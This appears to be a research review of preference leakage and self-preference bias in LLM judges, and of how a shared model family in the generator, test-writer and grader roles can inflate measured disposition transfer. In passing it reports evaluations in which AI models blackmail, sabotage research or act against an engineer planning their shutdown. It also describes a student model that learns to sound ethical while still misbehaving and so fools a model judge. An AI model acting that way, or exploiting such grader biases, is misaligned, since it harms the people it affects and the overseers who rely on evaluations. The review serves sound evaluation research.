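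Score = ½ · [ (W(i,i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j,j) − M(j)) / M(j) ]

Suppose two students each win 60% of their comparisons under their related judge and 40% under the other judge. Each student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under the related judge is 10 percentage points higher, so its score is 10/50, or 20%. The score is a percentage of the average win rate. If the true win rate is 50%, each judge has added 10 percentage points to its related student's win rate, not 20.

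The same disagreement produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If the weaker student wins 30% under its related judge and 10% under the other, the judges are still 20 points apart, but the score is 31%.

| Student | Generators, also the judges | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average | Arena-Hard, tie = half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 23.6% | 17.7% |
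| Mistral | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | −6.7% | −2.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral | Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.6% | 37.1% | 27.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o and Llama | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen | Llama and Gemini | 18.4% | 25.4% | 21.9% | 18.1% |

The last column is recalculated from the published win rates. Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for neither student, which lowers the averages in the denominator and makes the score depend on how often each judge declares a tie. Counting ties as half a win reduces the first Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 17.7%, close to the AlpacaEval figure. The −6.7% may be an error, since the published win rates give −1.5%, which also appears in the paper's appendix.

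The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large to be explained by chance in which questions the test included. The effect also appeared with Chinese training data and tests, where the average was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same student model in English. But rewording the judges' instructions changed the size of the effect, raising the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

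The effect of student size is also less clear than it first seemed. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues concluded that judges favour larger students more, because the Qwen students had higher scores than the smaller Mistral ones. In later tests within single families, larger students mostly had lower scores. For example, a Qwen 3 student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 31.8%, and one with 14 billion scored 25.6%.

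### Which judge is responsible?

The score combines how much two judges favour their own students, so it cannot show which judge is biased. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. The table shows how often each judge and the human majority preferred that judge's own student.

| Judge | Opponent trained by | Wins for own student, humans | Wins for own student, judge | Difference (points) |
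|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 47.0% | 59.8% | +12.8 |
| Gemini | Llama | 64.0% | 82.9% | +18.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 53.0% | 58.4% | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama | 62.0% | 67.8% | +5.8 |
| Llama | Gemini | 36.0% | 39.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 27.9% | −10.1 |

Gemini favours its own student by far the most. With 100 questions, differences of up to about 10 points could be chance, so the smaller differences are weak evidence on their own, but the full set of 805 questions supports the same pattern. There, the Llama judge, unrelated to either student, gave GPT-4o's Mistral student 49.5% of the wins against Gemini's student. Compared with Llama, GPT-4o gave its own student 5.6 points more and Gemini gave its own 12.7 points more, nearly the same as the differences from the human verdicts.

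Roughly two thirds of the best-known figure, 23.6%, seems to come from one Gemini model that is now old. The effect also appears without Gemini. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge, its pairing with GPT-4o scored 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students.

### Two readings of a zero

The score for GPT-4o and Llama is close to zero. The simplest explanation is that neither judge favours its own student, but the score would also be zero if both judges had the same preferences. For example, if both overrate GPT-4o's student by 10 points, GPT-4o's bias towards its own student cancels out Llama's bias against its own.

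Li and colleagues prefer the second reading. They argue that GPT-4o favours the style of Llama models and therefore also favours models trained on Llama's text. As evidence, they compare GPT-4's verdicts with human ones in older data, where GPT-4 gave Llama 2 a 79.5% win rate against a group of other models and humans gave it 73.6%. This evidence is weak because it involves an earlier judge and an earlier Llama, and because GPT-4 and the human raters declared ties at different rates.

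The paper's own human labels fit a shared taste better, but in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o's student was compared with Llama's, humans gave GPT-4o's student 62% of the wins, GPT-4o gave it 68% and Llama gave it 72%. Both judges therefore favoured GPT-4o's student more than humans did, Llama most of all. The sample is too small to settle the question, and counting ties as half a win suggests a third possibility for the Qwen students, that there was some leakage (8.5% on Arena-Hard). Llama's pairing with Claude also scored near zero, at −3.5% and 0.9%. A score near zero for a pair of judges therefore can't show that either is unbiased without a standard from outside the pair.

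### Closer relatives, higher scores

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o or Gemini. They first varied how closely the judges were related to the models that generated the training text.

| Relation of judge to generator | Judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Judge trained the generator, new prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
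| Judge trained the generator, same prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

For the two middle cases, a second generation of Mistral students trained on answers written by the first. The original judges favoured the second generation almost as much as the first. A generator that learned from a judge's text can therefore pass on that judge's preferences, even if its family seems unrelated to the judge's.

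The fall from 8.9% to 2.8% with the older series is harder to interpret. It could be because GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 are more distantly related to the generators, or because they are weaker judges. Two judges that chose at random would both produce a 50% win rate and so score zero, however closely they were related to the generators.

The same-series figure matters most for a current study, since a team is likely to write the data with one Claude or GPT model and grade it with a newer or larger one. By this measure, replacing the generator as judge with another model from its series removes more than half of the effect but leaves a detectable part.

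### What passes from generator to student

The score depended heavily on the training method. Fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave the 23.6% score. Preference training, in which the student learns from choices between two answers, gave 5.2%. Placing four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%.

Li and colleagues suggest that preference training makes a model less likely to memorise its data. The training material also differed between the conditions, which may matter more. In the preference condition, the students first trained on human-written answers, and the generators then only chose between pairs of answers. The students learned which answers GPT-4o or Gemini preferred, but did not learn to reproduce the generator's own prose. Studies that fine-tune students on conversations written by Claude resemble the 23.6% condition more than the 5.2% preference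 condition.

Li and colleagues also mixed the generator's answers with human-written text or with text from many other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The score rose as the generator's share increased from 10% to 100%, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

The score also varied by type of question. In the first version's figures, it was lowest for mathematics, at 7.7%, and rose to 16.5% for business, 21.0% for writing and 31.4% for programming. Li and colleagues write in one sentence that leakage is more significant for objective questions, but their data and the rest of their paragraph show more bias on subjective ones. Even the claim about subjective questions fits the data imperfectly, because they class programming as subjective, although a program can often check whether code works.

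They also sorted the judges' stated reasons into categories. The score was highest, at 32.4%, where the judge had cited fairness and responsibility, which includes whether advice addresses its risks and consequences. This category is the closest to a disposition. The lowest score, for completeness, was 27.9%, only 4.5 percentage points lower.

Training can pass on values as well as style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes student models that took on a teacher model's value preferences after training only on task data the teacher had labelled, even though the data contained no explicit questions of opinion. A judge that shares the teacher's values could then favour the student for both its conclusions and its style.

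### Traces that judges do not report

Judges did not seem to recognise answers from students trained on their outputs. Shown one answer at a time, GPT-4o correctly identified whether its student had written it 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8%. With two answers side by side, the figures were 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's score is so far below chance that it may have been able to tell the students apart but picked the wrong one, perhaps because the other student's answer looked better.

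Li and colleagues could nevertheless detect the students' origins from their text. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which of three students had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites a separate study by Wadhwa and colleagues that also found identifiable traces of teachers in their students' outputs. As with self-preference, such traces may affect a judge's grades even if the judge can't identify their source.

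To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge instead of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
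| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format nearly halved the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair and lowered it by about a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Changing the wording removed more than a third of the effect for GPT and Gemini, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters little holds only for Llama and Gemini. The study also had no control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without targeting any feature, so part of each reduction may come from giving both students the same new voice. About half of the leakage between GPT and Gemini remained even after the rewrites that reduced it most.

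### Correcting the verdicts

Li and colleagues then tested remedies on existing comparisons with human labels, using GPT-4 as the judge. They measured error bias, which is how much more often the judge agrees with humans when the humans prefer the favoured answer than when they prefer the other. A score of zero means the judge errs at the same rate in both cases. Wataoka and colleagues used essentially the same measure.

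The starting value was 17.8. It was 18.3 after telling the judge to be impartial and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. A single correction for all cases, estimated from the judge's probabilities on separate data, raised it to 20.7. A correction fitted to similar held-out examples with human labels cut it to 7.3, the only large improvement.

This remedy needs human labels, which teams using model judges usually hope to avoid, though a small set may be enough. It is also unclear how far the experiment measures leakage. The main text describes comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. The appendix adds that the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the measure would mostly capture self-preference.

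### A dose test with a Claude judge

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign of leakage in a more recent study with newer models, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 training conversations for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They held back 200 for testing and trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among other judges, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on six criteria and marked whether it contained an invented claim.

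The test for leakage subtracts the GPT judge's average score from the Claude judge's. If training on more Claude text made the Claude judge favour a student model more, this difference should grow between the smallest and largest training sets. DeShong and colleagues required the growth to appear in both students. For invented claims, where a higher rate is worse, the difference should fall instead.

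| Criterion | Change for the Qwen student | Change for the Granite student |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.109* | −0.053* |
| Completeness | +0.071* | −0.036* |
| Faithfulness to the scenario | −0.026 | −0.071* |
| Relevance | +0.002 | +0.015* |
| Following instructions | −0.042* | +0.002 |
| Safety | +0.003 | −0.066* |
| Rate of invented claims | −0.030 | +0.175* |

An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero. Nine of the 14 changes have one, far more than chance would produce, so the gap between the judges did depend on the training set. But the changes did not follow the pattern that leakage predicts. Three of the nine went in the predicted direction and six went against it, and no criterion showed the predicted change in both students.

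Other causes could easily produce such changes. More training raised the students' scores, and as answers approach the maximum score, a lenient judge has less room than a strict one to raise its scores. Claude was more lenient than GPT on correctness, so this alone would shrink the difference. Some Qwen answers also broke down into repeated or unrelated text, but only with the two larger training sets. Claude penalised these answers much more heavily than GPT did for failing to follow instructions, which could account for about half of the −0.042 in that row.

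### Why the two results can both be true

The dental-coach study tests something narrower than Li and colleagues did, so it is not a failed replication. Li and colleagues varied which model had written the training data and, in their mixing test, what share of the data that model had written. DeShong and colleagues varied only the amount of data, all of which Claude had written. A student may pick up most of Claude's manner from the first thousand conversations, seen three times each. The Claude judge's bias would then be the same at every dataset size, and the subtraction would remove it. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect such a constant bias.

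| | Li and colleagues | DeShong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The generator, or its share of a fixed total | The number of examples, all by Claude |
| Grading format | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
| What the subtraction removes | Differences in quality between students | Differences in leniency between judges, and any constant favour |
| Main weakness | Cannot separate two judges' biases without an outside standard | No student without Claude training |

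The dental study also used direct scoring, which makes a small effect harder to detect than pairwise comparison would. Every judge saw Claude's original answer as a reference when scoring correctness and completeness. This could lead the GPT judge to reward resemblance to Claude too, hiding a difference between the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an imperfect control because it often flagged invented claims that no other judge saw. DeShong and colleagues trained each student only once, so an unusual training run could have shifted any of the results.

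The absence of growth still counts against the idea that a Claude judge becomes steadily more generous as a student is trained on more Claude text. There is also no obvious sign of a large constant favour. At the largest size, Claude gave the Granite student 0.88 for correctness, within the range of 0.86 to 0.95 given by the three judges from outside the Claude and GPT families. This is weak evidence against a constant favour, because a strict judge biased towards the student could give the same score.

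Training the same students on Claude-written and GPT-written answers to the same dental scenarios would give a clearer result. Both judges could then grade both sets of students, as in Li and colleagues' design, which would reveal any constant favour towards students trained on text from the judge's own family.

### Indirect support and current practice

Direct replications with current judges are scarce. Awuni and colleagues studied a fixed set of models and explicitly excluded training pipelines from their design, so the family effect they found does not count as a replication. The nearest independent support comes from judges that grade descriptions of images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model for images and text, tends to favour two of its successors. One reused LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the other built on resources from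 the first one's line. But both successors also share other parts of LLaVA-1.5's training process, so the inherited data may not be the cause.

A judge can also acquire the bias through its own training. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues) examines smaller judges trained on a stronger model's verdicts and describes how they come to prefer that model's answers. A judge from a separate developer may therefore favour Claude or GPT text if it learned to grade from that model's verdicts.

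Some researchers design their studies to avoid the problem. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarise articles, excludes models from the teacher's and student's families from its panel of judges. It also grades summaries against the full article rather than the teacher's answer, so that students gain nothing by imitating the teacher. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supply the training labels and a different one for evaluation. It calls this set-up "leakage-free" only within the experiment itself, because the models' original training data may have included related text.

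## How does one family in all three roles inflate measured disposition transfer?

A study of disposition transfer usually scores the same student before and after training and reports the difference. This subtraction removes some of the judge's faults but not preference leakage, because training on a generator's text can change both how the student behaves and how closely its writing resembles the generator's.

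### What cancels and what does not

Write the rate that a judge reports for a student as a sum of three parts:

Reported rate = T + L + B

T is the true rate, the share of test situations in which the student really shows the disposition. L is the judge's leniency in points. B is a bonus for resemblance, the points it adds because the text is like its own family's. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues has similar terms, but they studied finished models, for which the favour is a constant. Training can change it. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the measured gain is:

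(T₁ + L + B₁) − (T₀ + L + B₀) = (T₁ − T₀) + (B₁ − B₀)

Leniency drops out. The inflation is B₁ − B₀, the growth of the bonus during training.

A hypothetical student admits its mistakes in 40% of test situations before training and 58% afterwards. The judge comes from the generator's family and is 5 points too lenient. It also gives the student a bonus of 0 points before training and 8 points afterwards. It therefore reports 45% and then 71%, a gain of 26 points, of which 18 are real and 8 are inflation. An unrelated judge that is 3 points too strict would report 37% and 55%, which are both too low but still give the correct gain of 18 points.

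The 8 points are an assumption, roughly equal to the effect that the CAREBench figures imply for a judge grading its own conduct. Nobody has measured how much such a bonus grows when a student trains on the judge's text.

Leniency cancels only if the same judge grades both times with the same instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that, on a classification task, more detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points and changing the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Upgrading the judge halfway through a project could therefore produce an apparent gain larger than the one in the example.

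Even with a fixed judge, the cancellation is inexact when the verdict is yes or no. A lenient judge wrongly passes some failures, and a student that has improved has fewer failures left to pass. If the judge passes every success and a share f of the failures, then:

Reported rate = T + f · (1 − T)

With f fixed at 20%, the judge's figures are 52% and 66.4%, a gain of 14.4 points when the true gain is 18. If resemblance raises f to 35% after training, the second figure becomes 72.7% and the measured gain becomes 20.7 points. Resemblance added 6.3 points, but the measured gain is only 2.7 points above the true gain because leniency at the fixed 20% rate had lowered it by 3.6.

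### Which students gain the most from the bonus

The size of the inflation depends on where the student started. The next table again uses the simple sum, with the invented models from the opening section. Alder Large is the judge, with a leniency of 5 points. Birch and Cedar come from other families.

| Student and training text | True rate | Bonus | Reported rate | True gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
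| Birch, trained on Alder text | 40% → 58% | 0 → 8 | 45% → 71% | 18 | 26 |
| Alder Small, trained on Alder text | 40% → 58% | 7 → 8 | 52% → 71% | 18 | 19 |
| Alder Small, trained on Cedar text | 40% → 58% | 7 → 2 | 52% → 65% | 18 | 13 |
| Birch, trained on Alder text without effect on its conduct | 40% → 40% | 0 → 8 | 45% → 53% | 0 | 8 |

The judge's bias inflates Birch's gain the most, because Birch's style is unfamiliar to the judge before training and familiar afterward. Alder Small already had most of the bonus before training, so its reported gain is nearly right even though both of its reported rates are at least 12 points too high. A study that uses a judge from the student's own family can therefore measure the gain well while getting the absolute rates badly wrong. This requires a student that already writes like the family before training, and a base model may not.

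The last row is the most worrying for research on transfer. Birch has learned to sound like a model that admits its mistakes, but it admits no more of them than before. The judge's scores still show an eight-point improvement, which would pass for modest transfer in many studies.

The bias can also make a real gain look too small. When Alder Small trains on Cedar's text, it loses part of the bonus and seems to improve by only 13 points. A judge may also be stricter with its own family's manner, which makes the bonus negative, so training on the family's text lowers the reported gain. Scores are also capped at 100%, which can shrink a gain near the top of the scale. In the example, a student that improves from 85% to 97% would get 90% and then 100% from the related judge, a gain of 10 points instead of 12.

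### What the author of the test prompts adds

If the same family writes both the training and test prompts, the two sets may be similar in style, and the student may show the disposition more readily than it would with real users. The higher rate is then real on those prompts but overstates how far the disposition transfers. Familiar prompts may also draw out more of the learned style, which increases the judge's bonus and inflates the measured rate even on those prompts.

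Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied the test-writing and judging roles separately and together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote passages in four languages with little written material, including Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the passages into English. The researchers measured bias as how many places higher a model ranks among the three when it runs the test itself than when the other two run it. To isolate test-writing, they scored the translations with an automatic metric unrelated to any of the models.

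| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Writes the test and judges | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Adding the judging role increased the bias for all three, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their results for judging alone, on passages written by people, complicate this conclusion because they show that the roles interact, but not by simple addition. Claude's bias was 0.30 as a judge alone, so its bias in both roles exceeds the sum of the separate ones. But GPT's was 0.44 as a judge alone, which is more than its bias in both roles.

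The effect shrank when the models wrote in English. On open-ended chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, while GPT still ranked its own responses 0.21 places higher than the other models did. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the text was. In languages the models wrote poorly, each repeated its own phrases, which made its text more distinctive than it was in English. Gemini repeated itself heavily in 22.3% of its passages in those languages.

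This is reassuring because most tests of dispositions are in English, but test scenarios are longer and more formulaic than chat prompts. Kutasov and colleagues had to tell Claude to stop using names such as Chen and Sarah in its synthetic documents, and noted that its simulated users often opened with a greeting or gave far more context than a person would. For a student trained on such scenarios and tested on others with the same patterns, the test is more like the training than the change of subject suggests.

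When a model takes a test it wrote, its advantage may come more from the answer key than from the questions. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate tests in mathematics and language understanding. They compared each model's accuracy with the average of all seven, on its own test and on a human-made one. Models did better on their own tests, by 0.10 of the average accuracy in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. The researchers then varied the questions' style, their subject matter and the answer key one at a time. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to give the same wrong answer in the test. Question style accounted for 15% and 9%.

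A disposition test relies on a definition of the behaviour rather than an answer key, and one model may supply that definition. In Bloom, the first stage expands the researcher's short description into a detailed account of what the behaviour looks like and why it matters, and the later stages reuse that account. A small error in the account can skew both the scenarios and the verdicts. A student trained on text from the same model family may have learned the same error and score well because of it.

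Models do not always score higher on prompts written by their own family. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of writing policy briefs from scientific papers, replaced prompts written by OpenAI's o3 with prompts by DeepSeek-R1 in case the o3 prompts favoured GPT-4o. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both fell by 10 to 12 points, so the new prompts were harder for both models and GPT-4o had had no special advantage. Such a difference in difficulty cancels out in a before-and-after comparison that keeps the prompts fixed.

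### When wording passes for conduct

Suppose the generator and the judge both treat pausing, naming the ethical tension and explaining the choice as signs of an honest model. A student can learn to pause and explain much more easily than it can learn to make the honest choice. Kutasov and colleagues print two training answers in which the models refuse. In one, the model lists its ethical obligations at length, including its opposition to deception, before it decides to use proper channels. In the other, it mostly analyses the task and its goals, then states that it will not engage in sabotage. A judge asked to rate ethical reasoning would probably score the first higher, while a program that checked for tampering would score them the same.

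Students trained on answers with the longer reasoning misbehaved in about 3% of tests, compared with 15% for students trained on plainer refusals. So a judge that rewards explicit reasoning may be rewarding something that predicts good conduct. But it would still be measuring the reasoning, and a student that has picked up only the phrases can score well and still misbehave.

A model judge's scores and a program's checks diverged in a different setting, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without a role, such as "cardiologist", in the prompt. The judge scored depth of expertise, and the program checked compliance with explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas. Adding a role raised the expertise score in seven of the eight models, by almost 20 points in the smallest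 Qwen model, but lowered compliance in all eight, by 17 to 30 points.

The models received only a prompt, with no training. The judge may have been right about their expertise, which is a different quality from obedience. But a study that used only the judge's score would have reported an improvement and missed a large loss in obedience. The same could happen with a student model that learns to sound conscientious.

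Acts that leave a trace are the safest outcomes to measure. A program can check whether the student changed a file, sent an email or reported the correct figure, and the student's writing style can't affect the result. Many dispositions can't be fully measured this way. A program can confirm that a model emailed the engineer who planned to shut it down, but a judge has to read the email to decide whether it is a threat. Self-preference can affect scores most when the judgment is entirely interpretive, such as whether an apology is frank or evasive.

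### *Teaching Claude Why*

Claude played an unusually large part in producing this study's training data. It wrote the advice conversations and tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI is tempted to misbehave. For the documents about its constitution, Claude invented the categories, then wrote and rewrote the drafts, and a final scoring step removed those that did not fit the constitution. A base model wrote the first set of fictional stories. The student models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models.

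The main tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, grew out of an earlier Anthropic study. It is unclear which model graded them, so this is not a confirmed case of one family in all three roles.

Training data selection offers a clear example of a grader that shares the student's blind spot. Kutasov and colleagues first kept only answers in which a model judge rated the assistant as having resisted temptation. Training on these reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then tried selecting answers with the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's ordinary training, and the result was worse. They believe that this model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations.

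Several features of the study limit how much inflation its main results could contain, whoever graded them:

- The students were Claude models. Like Alder Small, they probably had most of any bonus before the training began. The experiments that started from a base model gave the student and its baseline the same general chat training, so both had learned to write as an assistant.
- The outcomes are mostly acts. Whether a model blackmailed someone takes some interpretation, but much less than whether it gave wise advice.
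- Different sets of Claude-written text had very different effects. Without the final rewrite, the advice data achieved little, while omitting the earlier revision of the users' prompts left misbehaviour at only 2%. A general bonus for Claude's style would have helped all the students.
- Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. A judge that simply liked Claude's prose would have been likely to report an improvement in both.

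Self-preference bias is most likely to affect the scores for open-ended questions about the model's values, where a good answer agrees with the constitution. Student models that did better on these questions also blackmailed less often. This suggests that the scores track conduct to some degree, but it doesn't show that they accurately measure the size of each improvement.

### *Model Spec Midtraining*

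*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used students from outside the Claude family, which is the riskier arrangement if Claude also writes the data and judges. Between initial training and fine-tuning, the students trained on synthetic documents about their model spec, the written description of how they should behave. They were then fine-tuned on conversations that demonstrated that behaviour. In tests where an AI agent at a company discovers that it may be replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen 3 32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14% respectively.

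The blog post announcing the method doesn't name the model that wrote the documents or the one that graded the tests, so the overlap of roles is unknown. It also describes no comparison with human verdicts or a second judge. Even if Claude filled all three roles, a bonus of the size in the example would be far too small to explain a fall of 63 points. But a modest difference in resemblance could account for much of the smaller gap between 14% and 7% for Qwen 3.

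One experiment in the study is almost immune to the problem. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one a concern for affordable goods and the other a fondness for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each read documents about one spec and then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. A bonus for the generator's style would raise both models' scores, so it could not explain why their values moved in different directions.

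OpenAI used a related control in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained a model similar to its o4-mini on fictional scenarios about well-behaved AIs and compared it with one trained on documents in which AIs misbehave. If the same generator writes both sets, both students learn its style, so the effect of that style largely cancels when researchers compare them.

Other parts of the Anthropic study depend more on interpretation. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec that only stated rules with one that also gave the reasons for them and one that added more detailed rules. They checked whether the students' reasoning twisted their own policies to justify harm. Qwen 2.5 did this in 20% of cases with plain rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Deciding whether a model has twisted a policy is a subtle judgement, and a grader trained to value explained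 principles could be readier to accept reasoning in that style. There is no evidence that this happened, but the grader's family matters most for this kind of result.

### Bloom

Bloom doesn't train a model, so it has only two of the three roles. Claude Opus 4.1 filled both in the published results. A transcript counts as showing the bad behaviour if the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10.

Gupta and colleagues tested the judge against human labels, which neither of the training studies reports doing. They labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, or about three per behaviour. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92, still well above the correlations of 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-oss-120B. Opus and the humans agreed most at the two ends of the scale, which matters because the published rates depend on a threshold.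 In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one, Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error. The causes of these disagreements included heavy jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour.

A second Claude judge is clearly not an independent check on the first. Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.85 between Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about as high as the one between Opus and the humans. Sonnet agreed more closely with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.84) than with the humans (0.75). Opus and Sonnet still correlate at about 0.62 after controlling for the human scores, so when they differ from the human labels, they tend to differ in the same direction. They may share a mistaken standard, or both may be correcting errors in the human labels, and forty labels are too few to tell which.

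None of this tests whether the judge favours its own model family, and a high overall correlation can hide such a bias. A test would compare the average difference between the judge's and the humans' scores for Claude models with the same average for other models.

Gupta and colleagues also had several judges score the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. Consistency is useful for detecting small changes, but it doesn't show whether a judge is biased, since a biased judge can give the same biased score every time.

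In a further check, the team instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending the interests of inanimate objects, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten habits. It found no gap for self-promotion, and a manual review confirmed that the normal model promoted itself just as much. The pipeline can therefore detect a large change within one family. But many of the differences were huge. The rate for defending objects, for example, rose from near zero to about 70%, so the check is weak evidence that Bloom would measure an 18-point gain correctly. Both versions of each model were also Claude, so any same-family bonus would mostly have cancelled out.

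The choice of test-writer greatly affected the results. When four models ran the same scenarios, with Opus 4.1 as the judge throughout, GPT-5 barely brought out a habit of growing steadily more enthusiastic. The altered and normal models differed by about 1 point under GPT-5 and about 6 under the others. Opus 4.1 was best at exposing the habits in these experiments, but all the tested models were Claude, so it may be especially good at exposing habits in its own family. If so, that would work against Claude in the published comparison of 16 models and partly offset any favour from the judge.

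In one of the four published tests, the judge also knew whose work it was grading. The test measures whether a model picks its own work when it should be neutral, so the judge has to know which option is the model's. As a result, author labels as well as style can affect the verdict.

The roles in the three cases compare as follows:

| | *Teaching Claude Why* | *Model Spec Midtraining* | Bloom's published results |
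|---|---|---|---|
| Tested models | Claude | Llama and Qwen | 16 models from several developers |
| Writer of the training text | Mostly Claude | Not named in the blog post | None, since Bloom does not train models |
| Source of the test prompts | Tests based on an earlier Anthropic study, plus audits | The same line of tests, plus questions about preferences | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Grader | Unclear | Not named in the blog post | Claude Opus 4.1 |
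| Main checks | Variants of the training data, separate audits | Two specs with identical fine-tuning, four training runs | 40 human-labelled transcripts, ten planted habits |

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary which model family writes the training data, which writes the tests and which grades the answers. With two families, there are eight possible combinations. A full study would train student models on each family's text, test them on each family's prompts and have each family grade all the answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to appear in AI answers, warns that the risk is greatest when one model writes the altered text, the response and the score, but it does not test this.

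The dental-coach study by DeShong and colleagues comes closest to this set-up, since Claude wrote both the training data and the test scenarios and was one of the five judges. But they had no other family write the data or the tests for comparison. They also did not score the students before training, so there is no measured gain that could be inflated, and no dental expert has graded the answers. They tested only dental coaching, so the study does not measure disposition transfer.

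Overlapping roles can be harmless. In *User as Code* (2026), a study of systems that help an AI agent remember its users, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every system and also judged them. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all the same answers slightly more strictly, but it ranked the systems in the same order and gave the new system a wider lead over the weaker ones. This fits the sum at the start of the section. Gemini wrote every system's answers, so any bonus for its style was about the same for all of them and canceled out in the comparison.

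*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a similar check on a prompt-improvement method in which Llama 3.3 both guided the search and scored the result. The new method beat its rival by 4.68 to 4.50 under Llama and stayed ahead under every judge from another family. Llama had scored both methods' prompts during development, so again neither method had an obvious advantage from resembling the judge. A student from another family does gain that advantage over its untrained version when it trains on the judge's text.

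## How much of the bias does a mixed panel of judges remove?

On a mixed panel, a judge related to the generator gives only one of several scores. How much this reduces the inflation depends on whether the other judges reward the same features of the student's new style.

### Averaging the scores

The growth in a judge's bonus during training has two parts. The shared part, s, is the growth common to every judge on the panel, and the private part, u, is whatever one judge adds beyond that. If k judges all grade the student before and after training and the researchers average their scores, then:

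Inflation = s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k

When only one of the k judges has a private bias u, the panel's average bias is s + u/k, where s is the bias all the judges share. Averaging divides the private bias by k, and excluding that judge removes it, but neither changes s.

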